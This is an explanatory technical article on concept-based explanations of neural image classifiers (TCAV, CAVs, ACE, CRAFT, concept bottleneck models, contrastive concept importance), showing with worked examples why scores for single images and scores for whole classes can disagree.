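# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: why instance-wise and class-wise attributions can disagree

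## Concepts and the two levels at which their importance is scored

A neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of pixels and returns a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It computes these scores through millions of arithmetic operations with settings learned in training, and no engineer can tell from those operations why a picture of a zebra scored high for "zebra". Concept-based explanation is the branch of explainability research that tries to explain such scores using concepts people already know, such as stripes, a wheel, a patch of grass or, for a network that reads restaurant reviews, rude service. It gives each concept a number for its importance. That number can describe one picture or summarize a whole class of pictures, and the two numbers can lead to opposite conclusions.

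### Cutting the network in two

Most concept-based methods cut the network at one of its layers. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the cut as $f = g \circ h$. The part before the cut, $h$, turns an input $x$ into activations $a = h(x)$, the list of numbers that the chosen layer passes on. The part after it, $g$, turns the activations into logits, the raw class scores that a fixed last step converts into probabilities. For a class $k$,

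$$f_k(x) = g_k(h(x)).$$

Some papers swap the two letters. If the cut is just before the last layer, $g_k$ is a weighted sum, $g_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, with one fixed weight for each activation. If the cut is earlier, $g_k$ contains more layers, and the effect of changing one activation can depend on all the others.

### From heatmaps to concepts

Earlier methods explained a prediction by its pixels. A saliency map, or heatmap, typically measures how fast the class logit changes with each pixel and colours the picture accordingly. It shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard image classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap marked some regions of the photograph but did not explain the mistake. A concept analysis of the same prediction found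 "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow from their driveways.

Each heatmap also explains only one picture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of heatmaps for two cat pictures, one with brighter ears than the other. Someone would have to look through many such pictures to judge how important ears are to the class "cat". The researchers also trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and used the networks' accuracy on caption-free pictures to estimate whether they relied on the image or the caption. Fifty people then used heatmaps to rate how much the image and the caption each mattered to the network. The heatmaps led them to the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and people were about as likely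 to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The test was small, with three classes and two kinds of heatmap, but the results support using explanations that name a property outright and can cover a class with one number.

### Three ways to obtain a concept

Kim and colleagues start from labelled examples. To capture stripes, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both through $h$, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier computes $v_C \cdot a + \beta$ and labels a picture striped when the result is above zero. The vector $v_C$, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points to the striped side. Moving activations along it makes them more like those of striped pictures. Thirty pictures per concept, collected with an image search engine,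 were enough in one of the tests. The choice of layer also matters, since linear classifiers detected colours well throughout the network but became more accurate for objects and people in the later layers.

A CAV captures whatever separates the two sets, which may not be what the analyst intended. When the researchers trained one on pictures of chief executives and sorted striped images by similarity to it, pinstripes ranked highest. Even a random set of pictures yields some vector, so they retrain each CAV many times against different random pictures and reject it if the results are inconsistent.

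Hand-picked examples also limit the analyst to concepts somebody has already thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed that limit with an algorithm called ACE. It takes images of one class (50 were enough in their experiments) and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, computes the activations, and groups segments with similar activations. Each cluster, once outliers are removed, counts as a concept. Thirty people asked to spot the odd one out among six images succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with human-labelled concepts, so people could recognise the clusters as coherent. They agreed less on names, and on average only a little over half chose the most common word for a cluster. Some clusters were surprising.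 For "basketball", the highest-scoring concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected.

Clustering puts each segment into exactly one concept. Factorisation lets an input contain several at once, in different amounts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the two are versions of one problem. Stack the activations of many images into a matrix $A$, one row per image, and look for two smaller matrices with

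$$A \approx U V^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \text{so that for one image} \quad a \approx \sum_j u_j v_j.$$

Each $v_j$ is a concept direction and $u_j$ is the amount of that concept in the image. If the stripes direction is (2, 0, 1) and the grass direction is (0, 1, 1), an image with activations (4, 1, 3) consists of two units of stripes and one of grass. Methods constrain these numbers differently. ACE's clustering allows only one non-zero amount per row. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses, allows no negative numbers, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to compute the amounts while keeping only a few of them above zero. An analyst then names each concept by looking at the image crops that contain the most of it.

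Kůr and colleagues point out that, because the formula is approximate, scores computed from the amounts $u_j$ describe the output for the rebuilt activations, $g_k(\sum_j u_j v_j)$, which can differ from the network's real output. They prove that the difference is small when the rebuilding error is small and $g$ does not change too steeply. In practice the error can be sizeable. When Fel and colleagues applied non-negative factorisation to the last layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier, the relative error was 0.57.

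Sparse autoencoders add a further difficulty, because they can learn different concepts each time they are trained. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) retrained them on the same activations of large vision models, changing only the random seed. For one common type, the matched concepts of two runs had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical, so as a first approximation, half the concepts survived a rerun. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show on theoretical grounds that such instability is likely, and both papers propose designs that reduce it. Until a dictionary of concepts is stable, an image score from one run and a class score from another may refer to different concepts under the same name.

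### Finding a concept does not show that the network uses it

A network's activations for a photograph of a St Bernard may well contain "grass", since these dogs often stand on it, even if grass does not help the network recognise the dog. Fel and colleagues use this example to explain why extraction alone is not an explanation, and experiments with probes support their point. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations; the classifier behind a CAV is one. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered linguistic properties such as verb tense about equally well whether or not the model's task required them.

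*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that what a probe can read from the activations of an object-counting network can differ from what affects the network's answer. In the middle layers, swapping in other activations at the image patches that contained objects changed the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, the probe could read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but the same swap no longer changed the answer. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes interventions on the sparse-autoencoder features that a probe relies on most and on those to which the model's choice between "true" and "false" is most sensitive. Many of the features the probe relied on worked mainly as readouts and did not drive the behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also distinguishes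 information that activations contain from information that a decision depends on.

A large amount of a concept in an image does not necessarily make that concept important to the classification. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that a classifier that sums weighted concepts can greatly increase or reduce each concept's effect through its weight. Importance therefore has to be scored separately from the amount of the concept present.

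### One image or the whole class

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, distinguish two levels of score. An instance-wise attribution, $s_{C,k}(x)$, measures how much concept $C$ matters to the logit of class $k$ on one input $x$: how much did stripes matter to the zebra logit of this photograph? A class-wise attribution, $S_{C,k}$, is a single number for the class: how much do stripes matter to the network's treatment of zebras? It usually comes from the instance-wise scores by way of an aggregation rule,

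$$S_{C,k} = \mathrm{agg}\,\{\, s_{C,k}(x) : x \in X_k \,\},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of the class's inputs. Li and colleagues divide the credit within each image by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, and then take the mean over images. Kim and colleagues count the share of inputs on which a nudge towards the concept would raise the logit, which gives the TCAV score. The 2023 framework of Fel and colleagues includes a count of how often a concept is the most important one. A class-wise score on its own is a poor guide to single images. Li and colleagues complain that the concept methods of their day gave "steering wheel" the same importance on every picture of a car, including those in which no steering wheel was visible.

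Many authors call the two levels "local" and "global". *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses these words, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses them in much the same way. But the words also have another meaning. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls an attribution local if it measures how the output reacts to a tiny change in a feature, and global if it measures what the feature adds compared with a baseline such as zero. The paper illustrates this with a formula that predicts capital in ten years' time from two investments, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The second investment has the larger local attribution, because an extra dollar there adds almost ten times as much. But if somebody puts 100,000 dollars into the first and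 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final sum and the second only 10,000, so the first has the larger global attribution.

The rate of return in this example is a gradient, and the amount owed is the gradient times the input. For concepts, the corresponding quantities are sensitivity and contribution. Both describe a single investor, so both are instance-wise in Li and colleagues' terms. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) follow Ancona's usage in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* and warn readers that it differs from the other usage.

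### Three forms of disagreement

In a hypothetical zebra class of four photographs, the instance-wise score for each photograph is the concept's contribution to the zebra logit, calculated as the original logit minus the logit after the analyst sets the amount of the concept to zero. The class-wise score is the mean of the four instance-wise scores.

| Photograph | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
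| Close-up of a flank | +8 | 0 |
| Distant herd on a plain | +2 | +3 |
| Zebra caked in mud at a waterhole | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra half hidden by tall grass | +6 | −1 |
| Mean for the class | +4 | +0.5 |

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes six measures of how far two explanations agree, based partly on what practitioners said they look for. Several of them compare the signs or the order of the leading features, and both comparisons can also be made between the scores for an image and those for its class. Grass lowers the zebra logit in the photograph with tall grass but raises it on average, so the signs are opposite. In the image of the distant herd, grass outranks stripes, while for the class stripes lead by a wide margin, so the order is reversed. The scores can also differ in size, as with the muddy zebra, where stripes contribute nothing although they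 contribute four points on average. The reverse can happen too, when a concept determines the prediction for a handful of images but has an average score near zero.

All five rows of the table can be correct at once, because each image score describes one photograph and the class score in the last row is the mean of the four above it. Two scores contradict each other only if they are incompatible and concern the same network, logit, concept, measure, baseline and inputs. For example, an analyst might train two CAVs for stripes with different random pictures and find that, on the same photograph, one gives a positive sensitivity and the other a negative one. At least one of the vectors then fails to represent stripes, so the conflict reveals a fault in the method rather than a fact about zebras.

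Published comparisons often change several of these things at once. For example, comparing a TCAV score, which is based on sensitivity, with a concept's contribution on one image changes both the measure and the level, and either change could explain a difference between the scores. Correct scores can also be misinterpreted. The +4 in the bottom row is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that stripes helped the network recognise the muddy zebra.

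## The simplest case: a fixed class weight and a contribution that varies by image

An image's concept scores can differ from its class's scores even in a model that only multiplies and adds. Suppose that the logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of concept values,

$$f_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j \omega_{jk}\,u_j(x),$$

where $u_j(x)$ is the value of concept $j$ on image $x$, and training has fixed the weight $\omega_{jk}$ and the constant $b_k$. The natural class-wise score for a concept is its weight, which is the same for every image. The natural instance-wise score is its contribution, which here is simply $\omega_{jk}u_j(x)$.

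Let stripes have a weight of 3 for the class "zebra" and grass a weight of 0.5, with $b_k = 0$.

| Image | Stripes value | Grass value | Stripes contribution | Grass contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 1.53 | 1.9 | 0.77 |

On the third image, grass contributes the whole logit of 2.0 and stripes contribute 0, although the weight for grass is a sixth of the weight for stripes. In the earlier investment example, the weight corresponds to the rate of return, and the contribution corresponds to the money each investment yields.

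The mean contribution in the bottom row is another possible class-wise score. It equals the weight times the mean value, so it depends on which photographs the analyst collects. With two more images like the third, the means become 1.14 for stripes and 1.26 for grass, so grass ranks first even though the model has not changed. The weight does not depend on the collection, but it does depend on the units, so weights are comparable only between concepts measured on a common scale. If the analyst divides all the grass values by eight, the grass weight must rise to 4 to give the same logits. Grass then outranks stripes by weight, although every contribution is unchanged.

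Analysts often create such a scale by subtracting each concept's average over the training images and dividing by its spread, which makes below-average values negative. If the average for stripes is 0.5, subtracting it, without dividing by the spread, changes the third image's value from 0 to −0.5 and its contribution to −1.5. Stripes then have a positive weight for the class but a negative contribution on this image. The logit is unchanged because the constant rises by 1.5 to compensate, but the baseline is now an average image instead of one without stripes. If the weight is negative, a below-average value supports the class.

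### Bottleneck models and their two kinds of explanation

Concept bottleneck models compute concept values and predict the class from those values alone. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a trained network into one. In their experiments, they learn a CAV for each concept from 50 pairs of images, each pair having one image with the concept and one without. They use the position of an image's activations along that vector as the concept's value. They then train new class weights on these values, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

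The resulting weights are read as explanations of whole classes. In a model for skin lesions, blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks point towards malignancy, and regular streaks towards a benign lesion, as dermatologists would expect. In an image classifier, the class "rose" depends on the concepts flower, thorns and red.

Such weights describe the converted model, which can perform worse than the original. The drop was small for the skin model, which used only eight concepts and scored 0.947 on a measure of how well it separates the two diagnoses, against 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%. A hybrid version recovered most of the loss by adding a term computed directly from the activations. That term isn't tied to named concepts, so the concept weights no longer account for the whole logit.

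*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) explains a class by plotting its weights, and a single decision by plotting each weight multiplied by the concept's standardised value. In one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most. The lack of "a rosy breast" also raised the logit, because that concept's weight and value were both negative. The plot labels such cases "NOT".

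The same researchers corrected errors at each level. Their model had labeled a kitchen strainer a "poke bonnet", a type of hat. Setting the value of "a hat" to zero on that image corrected the prediction and changed no others. Changing a weight, however, affects every image. To correct a grasshopper mislabeled as a cricket, they raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and lowered it for crickets. Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images but made 17 correct ones wrong. A weight change that corrects one image can cause errors on others, so it needs to be checked on many images.

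### A high value is not a high importance

A seemingly simpler option is to ignore the weights and list the concepts with the highest values on an image. Aysel and colleagues compared three ways of ranking concepts in a post-hoc bottleneck model for 200 bird species, using photographs with human labels for 112 concepts. According to the labels, the top-ranked concept was present in 84% of the test images when concepts were ranked by value, 49% when ranked by the product of weight and value, and 39% when ranked by weight.

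Ranking by value does best here because the test checks only whether a concept is present, not whether it affected the prediction.

For an American redstart with a black throat, the top-ranked concept by weight times value was "white throat". Some of the mismatches that make up the 49% may be legitimate, since an absent concept can support a class when both its weight and its value are negative. Others suggest that the CAV does not measure the concept it is named after. When Aysel and colleagues marked the half of each image where the top concept was most active, the centre of the relevant body part lay outside that half 41% of the time.

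A concept bottleneck model can be highly accurate even when its concepts are mislabelled, as Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose the activations vary along $m$ independent directions and the bottleneck consists of at least $m$ random, meaningless directions. The final classifier can reconstruct the activations from the bottleneck's values and apply the original class weights, which reproduces the original predictions exactly. The paper traces unfaithful concepts to training images that look unlike those of the actual task, and to consistent labelling errors, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. A wrong name applies to both the weight and the contribution, so agreement between the class-wise and instance-wise scores is no evidence that the name is right.

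### What attribution methods compute at the last layer

Ordinary classifiers have no concept bottleneck, but most of them end in a weighted sum of activations, $w_k \cdot a + b_k$. Cutting the network just before this sum, at the penultimate layer, and replacing the activations by their approximation in concepts gives

$$g_k\Big(\sum_j u_j v_j\Big) = b_k + \sum_j u_j\,(w_k \cdot v_j), \qquad \text{so} \quad \omega_{jk} = w_k \cdot v_j.$$

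In the earlier factorisation example, the stripes direction was (2, 0, 1) and the grass direction was (0, 1, 1). If the zebra logit puts weights (1.5, 0.5, 0) on the three activations, stripes has a weight of 3 and grass has a weight of 0.5. The image's logit is 6.5 whether we calculate it from its activations, (4, 1, 3), or from its two units of stripes and one of grass.

Fel and colleagues derived formulas for what seven attribution methods compute in this setting. The last two columns of the table show what these formulas give for the third zebra image.

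| Method | What it measures | Result for concept $j$ | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradient of the logit | $\omega_{jk}$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | Mean gradient over noisy copies | $\omega_{jk}$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times concept value | $u_j\omega_{jk}$ | 0 | 2.0 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the logit without the concept | $u_j\omega_{jk}$ | 0 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients accumulated from a baseline of zero | $u_j\omega_{jk}$ | 0 | 2.0 |
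| RISE | Mean logit while the other concepts vary at random | $b_k + \tfrac12\big(\sum_i u_i\omega_{ik} + u_j\omega_{jk}\big)$ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| VarGrad | Variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper prints an extra factor of ½ for integrated gradients. A constant gradient does not produce one, and it would not affect the ranking.)

When an analyst runs saliency on the third image, the result is therefore still the fixed class weight, which ranks stripes first even though the photograph contains none. Gradient × input ranks grass first on the same photograph. The rankings differ because saliency returns a weight and gradient × input returns a contribution, though someone comparing them could mistake the difference for a fault in one of the methods.

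Fel and colleagues also prove that gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients and RISE get the best possible results at this layer on three tests of faithfulness. The deletion test sets concepts to zero, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the logit falls. The insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them back in the same order. The third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

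The proofs rely on the fact that removing several concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. The logit therefore falls fastest when the concepts with the largest contributions are removed first. On the third image, removing grass alone lowers the logit from 2.0 to 0, while removing stripes, the concept with the larger weight, leaves it at 2.0. In the correlation test, the sum of the contributions equals the fall in the logit, so the correlation is 1. RISE shifts and halves the contributions, which changes neither their order nor the correlation.

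These results are close to true by definition, since the tests define importance as the effect of removing a concept, and the contribution is that effect. They show that a weight is the wrong score for ranking the concepts in one image, though it may still describe the class well. They hold only for the rebuilt activations, and only at this layer, because concepts taken from an earlier layer can interact in the layers that follow.

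### Splitting the image and splitting the weights

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define relevance at both levels so that nothing in the logit goes unaccounted for. They allow a concept to span several directions instead of one, and assign everything outside the discovered concepts to a leftover component. The activations of an image then split into one part per concept, $a = \sum_l a^l$, and the instance-wise relevance of a concept is

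$$r^l = w_k \cdot a^l, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_l r^l = f_k(x) - b_k.$$

For the class, they split the weight vector in the same way, $w_k = \sum_l w_k^l$, and use the relative length $|w_k^l|/|w_k|$ as the concept's relevance. This class-wise score does not average over the class's images. Since a length cannot be negative, a concept that strongly lowers the logit also scores high, and only the instance-wise relevance shows whether a concept raises or lowers the logit. If the concepts overlap in direction, the squared lengths generally do not sum to $|w_k|^2$, which also depends on the angles between the components.

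The method also measures how much of the weight vector the concepts cover between them. With $w_k^{\perp}$ for the leftover part, this completeness score is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w_k^{\perp}|^2}{|w_k|^2}.$$

When the score is one half, the concepts can still explain much more or much less than half of an individual image's logit. Suppose stripes, grass and the leftover component each occupy one of three activations, with class weights (3, 0.5, 3), so $\eta \approx 0.51$. On an image with activations (1.0, 0.2, 0.1), stripes and grass contribute 3.1 of a total of 3.4. On another with activations (0, 0.2, 1.0), they contribute 0.1 of 3.1.

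Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a police van, using enough concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5. Windows and livery ranked highest for both the image and the class, and only the leftover component, mostly background, lowered the logit. When they painted over concepts in test images in order of importance, accuracy fell faster with their concepts than with those of ACE, the clustering method. But they ranked their own concepts separately for each image, whereas ACE provides only a class-wide ranking, so part of the difference may come from ranking per image rather than from better concepts.

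### Why this class and not another?

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so only differences between logits affect its choice. Adding 10 to the weight of grass in every class raises all the logits for an image by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But grass now has a zebra weight of 10.5 and ranks above stripes.

Aysel and colleagues also compared each concept's weights across the 200 bird species with the human labels. For black eyes, the similarity was −0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. They take such values as a warning about the explanations. But adding a constant to all 200 of a concept's weights would change the similarity without changing any predictions, so the figure is weak evidence about how the model tells species apart.

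To explain why the model prefers class $k$ to class $l$, one can score the concepts on the difference between the two logits, called the margin:

$$f_k(x) - f_l(x) = (b_k - b_l) + \sum_j u_j(x)\,(\omega_{jk} - \omega_{jl}).$$

If "horse" also gives grass a weight of 0.5, grass has no effect on the margin between "zebra" and "horse", even on the third image, where it supplied the whole zebra logit. If the horse weight is 0.8, grass contributes $4.0 \times (0.5 - 0.8) = -1.2$ to the margin, because it raises the horse logit more than the zebra logit. In the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues, "citrus" has a strong positive weight for both "orange" and "lemon", and the model separates them largely by colour.

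In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply this idea to concepts found automatically. They extract ten concepts per class from the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 by non-negative factorisation and attribute the margin to them with integrated gradients. At that layer, a concept's score is its value times the difference between its weights for the two classes. To describe a pair of classes, they average both the signed scores and their absolute values over many images.

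The main example compares the beagle with the English foxhound, two breeds the network often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts had a strongly negative average score, so it favoured the foxhound even though it came from images of beagles. Another was important for the beagle logit but much less important for the choice between the breeds. Splitting the scores by logit showed that several concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the choice partly cancelled. The network confuses the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback less often, and in that comparison more of the same concepts raised the beagle logit while hardly raising the ridgeback logit.

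To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes. Removing concepts chosen by the contrastive score shifted the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. It also worked better than removing concepts chosen by ordinary class importance, especially where the concepts favoured the rival. The ordinary scores followed CRAFT, whose measure is never negative, so some of this advantage may come from the contrastive score having a sign rather than from its comparison with a rival.

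A further test on 12 target classes compared how changing the top contrastive concepts affected the margin and a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. For the beagle and the foxhound, the changes also considerably affected the evidence for "dog". The effect became more specific to the pair as the rival became less related to the target. The scores identify concepts that matter to a choice but are not necessarily unique to it. Visser and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the factorisation loses information. Each class also has its own set of concepts, so the classes cannot all be compared on one common list.

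Contrasting two classes can reveal features that are missing from both classes' explanations. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, extracted six concepts each for the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial manipulation. Both sets showed mainly noses, eyes and ears, and looked almost the same. They then trained a linear classifier to separate activations that supported one breed from those that supported the other, and extracted new concepts from the activations that supported the malamute. Three of the six new concepts showed paws on grass, grass alone and what looked like the tops of human heads.

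Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the last of these by pasting a person into 60 images that the network had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.38 to 0.27, while that of "malamute" rose from 0.20 to 0.27. A black patch in the same place slightly lowered both, so covering part of the picture does not explain the rise. But the person came from a photograph that the network had classified as a malamute, and other details in the cut-out may have contributed to the rise. Repeating the test with people cut from husky photographs would help distinguish the effect of the person from the effect of those details.

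## TCAV: how counting signs turns image scores into a class score

If the layers after the cut do more than add up weighted activations, a class has no fixed weight for a concept, so an analyst has to measure the concept's effect on each image and combine the results. In 2017, Kim and colleagues proposed a method for this called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

### From a direction to a score

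The first step is to learn the CAV, $v_C$, as described earlier, here scaled to length 1. The analyst then computes the sensitivity of the class logit on each image,

$$s_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h(x) + \epsilon v_C) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

The gradient $\nabla g_k$ gives the rate at which the logit changes with each activation, and its dot product with $v_C$ is the logit's rate of change in the direction of the concept. This rate describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change to the activations at one layer, not an edit to the photograph.

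Sensitivity can differ between images because the gradient depends on the image. Suppose the zebra logit depends on the amount of stripes $u$ as $4u - u^2$, so that more stripes raise the logit only until $u = 2$. The sensitivity is $4 - 2u$, which is +2 for a photograph with $u = 1$ and −2 for one with $u = 3$, although both have a logit of 3.

The third step is to count the images with a positive sensitivity:

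$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : s_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

The last step is a significance test to guard against meaningless CAVs. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs for the same concept and compute a TCAV score from each. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the usual threshold because they test two hypotheses, and they report only results that pass.

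A random direction has an average TCAV score of 0.5, because it is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it flips the sign of every sensitivity. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some CAVs for "dotted" gave high scores for zebras. The test filtered them out, and with the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked first.

An effect can pass the test without being large or widespread. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 passes easily.

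Many of the experiments use relative CAVs, which separate one concept from other concepts instead of from random pictures. With only two concepts, the direction for stripes against dots is the reverse of the direction for dots against stripes. If no image has a sensitivity of exactly zero, the two TCAV scores sum to 1, so a low score for dots may add no information beyond the high score for stripes.

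Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others pointed to bias, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron". The best evidence that the scores reflect what a network uses comes from the networks trained on captioned photographs. Their accuracy on caption-free pictures indicated that they relied mainly on the image to recognise cabs, and the TCAV score of the image concept was high for that class. For cucumbers, both the accuracy on caption-free pictures and the image concept's score rose as the training captions became less reliable. These results support TCAV as a description of classes, but accuracy over many pictures cannot confirm the sensitivity measured on any one of them.

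The researchers also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 in photographs of the retina. For grade 1 (mild), aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high TCAV score. The network often graded mild cases as 2, and the consulting doctor wanted it to give these aneurysms less importance at grade 1. But a positive effect on the grade 1 logit cannot explain the error by itself. We would also need to know whether the aneurysms raise the grade 2 logit by more, and for which patients.

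### What the count leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use its size, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. The table shows four hypothetical classes of 100 images each.

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 images at +0.01, 10 at −5 | 0.9 | −0.491 | 0.509 |
| 100 images at +0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
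| 50 images at +5, 50 at −5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 images at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first class, the score of 0.9 suggests that the concept supports the class, while the negative mean suggests that it works against it. Both numbers are correct. A small step towards the concept would raise the logit on 90 of the 100 images but lower the average logit over all 100, because each of the ten negative sensitivities is 500 times as large as a positive one. The mean of absolute values shows that the concept has an influence, but not in which direction.

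In the third class, the positive and negative values cancel, so the concept looks neutral by both the count and the mean, although the logit responds to it strongly on every image. If each of the 500 CAVs gave this result, the concept would also fail the significance test, and an analyst following the procedure would discard it. The test therefore cannot distinguish a concept that doesn't matter from one that matters in opposite ways on different images.

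The last row shows a smaller ambiguity. The formula counts only values above zero, so a concept gets a TCAV score of 0 whether it has no effect on any image or lowers the logit on all of them.

Counting signs is still useful because one image with an extreme gradient cannot dominate the result, and the length of the CAV does not affect it, whereas doubling that length doubles the mean. Scaling every CAV to length 1 removes this arbitrary factor, but the means, like the weights in a linear model, still depend on the units of each concept. But once an analyst has the sensitivities, computing their mean and the mean of their absolute values takes almost no extra computation, and reporting both beside the count would reveal cases like the first and third rows.

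### Opposite signs on two dalmatians

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give an example of such variation within a real class. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each by a vector called a token. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others, and an extra classification token collects the information for the prediction. For each patch $i$, the researchers calculate

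$$s_i(x) = \bar A_i \,[\nabla g_k(h(x))]_i \cdot v_C ,$$

where $[\nabla g_k]_i$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to the patch and $\bar A_i$ is the average attention weight from the classification token to it.

They mapped these values for the concept "dotted" at layer 6 on two photographs of dalmatians. In one photograph, the visibly dotted regions had positive values. In the other, some dotted regions had negative values, although the class, the concept and the layer were the same. Eggen and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency.

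Attention weights are never negative, so the change of sign must come from the gradient. The network may respond to dots differently in different images, with more dots raising the dalmatian logit in one and lowering it in another, as in the $4u - u^2$ example. Another possible explanation is that the CAV captures something besides dots. Two photographs are not enough to tell which is right. One could fade the dots in the second photograph and see whether the dalmatian logit rises, as the negative values would suggest. The maps also use a separate colour scale for each photograph, so they do not show which effect is larger.

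For their class score, Eggen and colleagues average the values over the patches of each image and count the images with a positive average. Opposite signs can therefore cancel first within an image and then across the class. If two dotted patches each have a value of +0.3 and twenty background patches each have a value of −0.05, the sum is −0.4, so the average is negative and the image counts as negative even though both dotted patches are positive.

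In another case, the image-level and class-level results agreed. In a photograph of a dog sled, the regions showing huskies had mostly strong negative values for the concept "Siberian husky", and its class scores were comparatively low. Kim and colleagues had found the same concept important for dog sleds, but they used different networks and a score that did not include attention.

### At the penultimate layer, every image has the same sign

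Opposite signs are impossible if the analyst cuts the network at the penultimate layer. The logit there is $g_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, and its gradient is $w_k$ whatever the activations are. Hence

$$s_{C,k}(x) = w_k \cdot v_C \quad \text{for every } x, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v_C > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier factorisation example, stripes had a weight of 3 for the zebra logit and grass 0.5. Both get a TCAV score of 1, so we cannot rank them by the count. At this layer, each image's sensitivity always matches the class score only because the calculation no longer depends on the image.

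*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this result as a theorem and uses it to compute a single product, $w_k \cdot v_C$, instead of a gradient for every image. It also proposes using the resulting score as a stand-in for the TCAV scores of the four layers before the penultimate one. It replaces the usual linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), with SignalCAV, which gives a vector proportional to the difference between the average activations of two sets of images.

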